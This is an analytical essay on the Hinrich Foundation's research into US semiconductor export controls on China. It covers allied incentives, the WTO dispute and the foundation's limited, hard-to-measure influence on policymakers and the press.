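In the Hinrich Foundation's *The need for alliances in US tech denial strategy* (2025), Picarsic and de La Bruyère want tighter export controls, but they think the existing ones reward companies for getting round them. When American suppliers leave the Chinese market, allied suppliers that stay have fewer competitors, so an ally earns more by refusing to join the controls the more effectively Washington restrains its own companies.

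Fuller describes almost the same incentive but concludes that controls should stay narrow, because allies and companies will tolerate only so much lost business. Picarsic and de La Bruyère would instead write common controls into trade and investment deals and offer access to other markets as compensation. Their plan depends on allies trusting Washington to keep its side of the bargain, and they concede that most allied governments reacted badly to the April 2025 tariffs. Yet their article from two months earlier had recommended tariffs as part of the answer.

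### What the gap between AI models can show

The chip controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). But a small gap between Chinese and American models would not settle whether the controls work. Opponents could say that years of restrictions had achieved little, and supporters could say that there would be no gap without them.

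A small gap is consistent with both claims because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Allen made the supporters' case in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025), asking where Huawei would be in "an alternative universe" without them.

Chinese developers also never faced a complete embargo. They bought Nvidia's slowed-down chips until late 2023 and then the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered H20s to stockpile in early 2025 because they expected a ban (column in the Taipei Times, 2025). Developers can also narrow the gap with a stronger model by training partly on its answers, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently.

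Benchmarks measure how well a model answers, but the controls may mainly affect how many copies of it a company can run. A Chinese developer could have a model nearly as good as an American one and still lack the chips to serve as many customers or run as many experiments. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, bases much of his case on this kind of advantage.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's main obstacle was access to high-end chips rather than money, according to the Taipei Times column. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but credits DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic training data rather than to the most advanced chips. Both accounts can be true, because efficient methods make scarce chips go further, but a competitor with more chips can adopt the same methods.

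Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei's AI chips lagged Nvidia's best but compared favourably with those Nvidia was selling in China. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China. That is close to the ratio between the H200 and the H20, so the speaker was probably comparing the H200 with what Nvidia could legally sell there rather than with Huawei's best chip. If so, the two statements are compatible. The H200 decision mattered more than the H20 one because the H200 gave Chinese developers something clearly better than Chinese chips, which were similar in quality to the H20.

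On this evidence, the controls have reduced China's access to computing power but also helped Chinese chip makers win customers. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on timing. If the next few years of AI development are decisive, delaying China now could be worth facing a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. Otherwise, Fuller's warning carries more weight. He wrote five months before ChatGPT's release and his article doesn't mention AI, so he was weighing only the long-term lead in chips.

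### Why the WTO has not settled the matter

In February 2017, three years before Capri's first chip report, Olson, one of the foundation's trade specialists, predicted in the Hinrich Foundation's *US-China tech war will start with semiconductors* (2017) that Chinese subsidies and forced technology transfers would lead to conflict between the two countries. He saw three possible American responses: leave the outcome to the market, challenge China's policies through trade law and the WTO, or support the American industry. He did not include refusing to sell, which later became the dominant policy. Olson hoped for a negotiated settlement with more openness about state support, better protection of intellectual property and clear rules on investment. By 2023 he was writing about a "considerably more fraught" chapter in the relationship.

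China took the chip dispute to the WTO on 12 December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first stage of a case. It has since expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, examines China's two main claims under that agreement, the GATT. Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to any country. China argues that the United States breaks this rule by presuming approval for licences to some countries and refusal for China. Article XI forbids most limits on the quantity of exports, including limits imposed through licences.

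Article XI of the GATT, the WTO rule that forbids a ban on chip sales, makes an exception for duties and taxes, so it would allow a tax on those sales. A tax on sales to China alone would still have to satisfy Article I of the GATT. American law allows a ban, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raises this as a possible problem for the government's share of H20 revenue.

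The American defence rests on the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war or "other emergency in international relations", and trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. AI chips are hard to place in the military category because the same processor can run a shopping site or analyse satellite images, and the seller may not know which. This category covers nearly every chip if "indirectly" extends to any that might someday reach an army, but it leaves out most of the controls if the word extends only to known military sales.

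Washington holds that WTO panels may not review issues of national security. The office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2022), repeated this position three days before China filed its complaint, when it rejected WTO rulings against American steel and aluminium tariffs. Since 2019, however, WTO panels have given governments wide discretion over what their security requires but have decided for themselves whether a war or emergency exists. Jaffe considers the chip case surprisingly close on both the basic obligations and the security exception. The revenue-sharing deal and the H200 licences may have made the case harder for Washington, since China can now ask why a sale that endangered American security in 2024 became acceptable later.

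However, as of Jaffe's article, China had not requested a panel of judges, which a complainant can do once consultations have failed for 60 days. A victory would bring China little. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a ruling under appeal does not take effect. According to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, the United States has kept every security ruling it has lost from taking effect by appealing it. A narrow reading of the exception could also be used against China's own mineral controls, which may be another reason China has not pursued the case further.

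In *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution*, written for the Wilson Center in Washington, former WTO spokesman Keith Rockwell says that the revival of the WTO's dispute system is "not in the cards any time soon". He argues that governments are adopting more and more security, industrial and environmental measures that could break rules nearly 30 years old, and that few would accept a ruling that overturned those measures.

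A Hinrich Foundation explainer on national security in trade says that the WTO's national security exception works only if members use it in good faith, because one country's abuse could set off a cascade of similar claims. The chip controls and China's mineral bans look much like that cascade, although each government would say that its own measures are justified. Maria Pagan, a former US ambassador to the WTO, sets out Washington's complaints about the organisation in *In Search of a Clearer Tune* (2025), an essay for the foundation, but still argues that the United States should stay.

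As a result, Washington and Beijing can change the terms for other Asian economies at short notice. In *AI as a Trade Weapon in the Great Power Contest*, written for the foundation, Paterson (2026) thinks that rivalry has made global AI rules nearly impossible and that competing blocs may form around each country's technology. He also suggests that trade in chips could stagnate as both countries pursue self-sufficiency. Stagnation was still far off in 2025, when, by his own account, demand for AI hardware was driving record exports from Taiwan.

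Deborah Elms, the Hinrich Foundation's head of trade policy, described what such uncertainty does to companies in press comments of 15 July 2025 about tariffs, which the foundation collected on its website. She said some Asian firms had rushed out goods before rates rose while others had postponed production, and that the uncertainty discouraged investment in new capacity. She thought a tariff that hit everyone about equally did less damage than one that hit a single country's producers hardest. Case-by-case chip licences create both uncertainty and unequal treatment, because approval depends on the destination and can change with short-term politics. Elms also doubted that anyone could certify compliance with Trump's threatened penalties on countries that trade with Russia. The Chip Security Act would set companies a comparable task for processors that may pass through several owners and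 countries before they reach a data centre.

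## How far does the work reach policymakers and the press?

The foundation's chip research circulates among trade specialists, and journalists quote its staff. Deborah Elms, its head of trade policy, has testified before a commission that advises the US Congress. But no export-control decision is known to be based on the foundation's work.

Reposts and press quotes are weak signs of reach, because a website can repost a report that hardly anyone reads, and a reporter on deadline may quote whoever is available. Testimony or a citation in an official document is stronger evidence, because it shows at least that the argument reached officials. Showing influence on policy would require a decision that officials would have made differently without the work.

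### Republication

The Washington International Trade Association posted Capri's first chip report in January 2020 and the follow-up on American manufacturing in June 2021. It also keeps a full copy of the first report on its site. The association's members work on trade policy, so the postings put the reports in front of a relevant audience, but both pages carry only introductory text and a link, with no assessment from the association.

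The Pacific Basin Economic Council, a business association, promoted the 2021 report in a one-paragraph notice. The council had long known the foundation's founder. A photograph on the Hinrich Foundation's website shows him presenting a gift to Wu Yi, a former Chinese vice premier, at the council's 2005 general meeting in Hong Kong. The council may have promoted the report as much because it knew him as because of the report itself.

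Reposting also takes little effort, since the Hinrich Foundation's *Media resources* invites anyone to republish its research with attribution. The foundation's own audience figure isn't much more informative. The Hinrich Foundation's *Celebrating our 10th Anniversary* reports that its trade research had "engaged with over 2 million global readers" by 2022, including policymakers. That averages about 200,000 a year across every trade topic, and the total doesn't distinguish policymakers from other readers.

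### Press quotations

The clearest recent example on chips is from August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their China chip sales. "You either have a national security problem or you don't," Elms told the BBC, adding that a payment would not remove the problem. City AM's *Nvidia and AMD to pay US 15 per cent cut on China* and Arise News' *Nvidia, AMD Strike Deal to Pay 15% of China Chip Sales* carried the same remark. All three reports named the foundation, but they reflect one repeated comment rather than three separate requests for its opinion.

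Elms was right that money doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. If the administration had replied that the H20 was never much of a threat, it would have had to explain why it blocked sales that April. The criticism did not stop the practice. When President Trump approved H200 sales that December, he announced that the government would take 25%.

Elms spoke for the foundation, which employs her. Appearances by its part-time fellows are harder to count as the foundation's, because interviewers often introduce them by their other titles. In ECIPE's *GEP Episode 112 Transcript* (2025), the host introduces Capri by mentioning his book, his university post and his years at KPMG. The February 2025 interview with Capri gives his university post first, but it also mentions his Hinrich fellowship and links to his work on the foundation's site. The foundation commissioned much of the research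 behind the book, so it probably gets less credit than it deserves when he discusses the book.

By 2025 Stephen Olson was commenting on US trade policy as a visiting senior fellow at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore think tank, so those comments are weak evidence of the foundation's present reach. Keith Rockwell has also written for another institution, the Wilson Center.

The Hinrich Foundation gives reporters a list of five experts and their subjects. Elms has the most subjects, from tariffs to climate, but they don't include semiconductors or export controls. Capri's include technology and trade. The BBC may have wanted a trade expert in Asia who could comment quickly, rather than an authority on chips.

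### Training journalists and future officials

The foundation also pays for training for journalists. In June 2019 it sponsored the first international trade fellowship run by the National Press Foundation, an American non-profit. The programme has become a yearly workshop for journalists based in Asia, and the 2025 session ran from 22 to 25 June in Singapore.

According to the National Press Foundation's *Six Decades of Asian Business Acumen*, the Hinrich Foundation funds the programme but the National Press Foundation is "solely responsible for the content". Its subjects include global value chains, trade enforcement and China's view of Trump, and all of these would help a reporter cover export controls.

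A sponsor that leaves the agenda alone can still benefit when reporters meet its people and keep their phone numbers. Merle Hinrich took questions from the fellows and gave his views on current trade events. Capri spoke about techno-nationalism in a National Press Foundation webinar series that the Hinrich Foundation supported during the pandemic. Finding out whether the training changes coverage would require comparing what fellows wrote before and after the workshop with the work of similar journalists who did not attend.

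The foundation's scholarships are a slower way to reach policymakers. It had granted 260 by 2022, and some of the graduates now work in government. The foundation's description of its alumni does not show how many do or how senior they are, which would matter more than the total number of scholarships. A graduate who becomes a trade negotiator may well remember the foundation's support, but will not necessarily share Capri's view of chip subsidies.

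According to its *Trade research support*, the Hinrich Foundation reviews outside research proposals twice a year and lists "policy development" among the purposes of the work it backs.

### Testimony in Washington

The best-documented official use of the foundation's expertise is Elms's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 23 May 2024, which she gave by video from Singapore. The commission listed her under her Hinrich title. It holds hearings to prepare its annual report to Congress.

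She appeared at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024) to explain how the rest of Asia saw American policy. She described how measures aimed at China hurt suppliers in other countries. A parts maker, for instance, can lose its contract because of a tariff on finished electronics, even if it never knew it was part of a US–China supply chain. She urged Congress to be cautious with national security exceptions and to seek US membership in Asian trade agreements, such as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), the successor to a pact that the United States left in 2017.

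Her testimony mentions export controls only in passing. The "de minimis" rule she discusses is the customs exemption for low-value parcels, not the export-control rule of the same name. The commission heard from three other witnesses on a separate panel about keeping technology from China. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, speaking on a panel about investment, said that about 75% of licence applications to deal with companies on the Entity List succeed, and called this a hole in the system. Capri had written in 2020 that US agencies approve the vast majority of licences, but he was explaining that a control is not a ban.

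Elms's written statement cites two articles from the foundation's website, one on Chinese technical standards and one on small companies' access to trade. This puts the foundation's research into an official record, but she chose the citations herself. They would be stronger evidence of the research's reach if the commission's staff had found the articles independently and relied on them.

She told the commission that China had been "steadily building the trade dependencies" of its neighbours, but the trade tables she cited only partly support this. They show China's share of each country's combined exports to China and the United States. Between 2017 and 2023 that share rose from 24% to 44% for Vietnam and from 54% to 73% for Indonesia, but it fell for four of the eight countries, including Japan and South Korea. The import figures fit her claim better, with China's share rising in five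 of the eight.

The table's figures for India are hard to accept. It puts China's share of India's exports at 57% in 2017, although India sold several times as much to the United States as to China that year. The measure also leaves out all other trading partners, so China's share can rise even as a country's total trade becomes less dependent on China. Elms's broader point, that Asian governments don't share Washington's view of the Chinese threat, does not depend on these numbers.

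She had asked Congress to be careful about changing the parcel exemption because small Asian exporters rely on it, but the commission recommended abolishing it in its annual report that November. Congress voted in July 2025 to repeal the exemption from 2027, and the Trump administration suspended it for all countries in August 2025. The United States has not joined the CPTPP either.

The foundation published the testimony on its own site five days after the hearing, under the title *What Asia needs from US global economic strategy* (Elms, 2024). It is unclear how often WTO papers or Asian governments cite the foundation. Such citations would be a better test of its reach than attention in Washington, because the foundation writes mainly about Asian trade and its staff live in Asia.

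### Research aimed at governments

Two of the foundation's projects give governments something easier to use than an essay, namely a ranking and a sum of money.

The ranking, called the Sustainable Trade Index, scores 30 economies on whether they can keep trading without damaging their growth, society or environment. The Economist Intelligence Unit compiled the first editions, beginning in 2016, and the Swiss business school IMD took over in 2022. Comparing rankings across that change is risky, since a country's position can move when only the method has changed.

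The index covers technology in its economic part, through indicators of technological infrastructure and innovation that describe an economy's general capacity. A minister could not use them to judge whether the country's factories could survive the loss of a Dutch lithography machine, so the index adds little to the foundation's work on chips.

The sums of money come from AlphaBeta, an economics consultancy that wrote a series of reports for the foundation on what it called the digital trade opportunity in countries including Australia, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. AlphaBeta used case studies to estimate how much each digital tool, such as cloud computing or data analysis, saves or earns for a business, and scaled the result up to whole industries. It then estimated how much larger the benefit could be in 2030 if companies made full use of the tools.

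Suppose retailers in one country spend $9 billion a year on holding stock, and software cuts this cost by 10% for those who use it. If a third of the industry uses the software today, the benefit is $300 million. Full adoption would raise it to $900 million, even if the industry doesn't grow. Most of the increase in an estimate like this comes from the assumption about adoption.

In its 2019 report, AlphaBeta put the current value to Vietnam's domestic economy at 81 trillion dong (about $3.5 billion) and estimated that it could reach 953 trillion dong (about $42 billion) by 2030. That nearly twelvefold rise would require growth of more than 20% a year. The 2030 figure is what might happen if almost everything went well, not a forecast.

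The word "trade" is also a problem, because a Vietnamese shop that manages its stock with software gains from the software whether or not any data crosses a border. Some of these tools depend on foreign servers, but much of the benefit would survive restrictions on data flows, so Vietnam would lose less than the full $42 billion by imposing them. The case studies may also favour companies for which the technology worked. "Economic value" in these estimates includes savings of cost and time, so it is wrong to read the total as a share of GDP.

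A single figure in local currency is convenient for an official who has to justify a digital trade negotiation, and people are more likely to repeat it than a careful argument about supply chains. Even if they did, that would not mean the research had influenced policy. The series favoured letting data move freely between countries, but in 2022 Vietnam issued a decree requiring domestic companies to store certain user data inside the country.

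### Policy decisions

Some American policies resemble what the foundation's authors had discussed, but at least one was already well under way when they wrote about it. Capri's 2021 report examined how far subsidies could revive American chip manufacturing, a year before Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act. The Senate had already approved a bill with about $52 billion for chips on 8 June 2021, a week before the Washington International Trade Association posted the report.

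The rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC came four months after Capri's first report. The report could have influenced the rule, but Capri had not proposed it and had expected Washington to take a different approach.

A closer match came in October 2025, when the United States signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that included commitments on export controls. Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère had argued for writing common controls into trade deals in work the foundation published that year. However, the administration had been adding security terms to its trade negotiations since the spring. Picarsic and de La Bruyère also work for a Washington think tank with its own access to officials, so even if someone in government took up their idea, it may not have come through the foundation.

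An official may read a report and change their mind without ever citing it. The foundation explains technical rules in plain language, which suits that kind of reader. Evidence of such influence would have to come from officials themselves, in interviews, memoirs or released correspondence.
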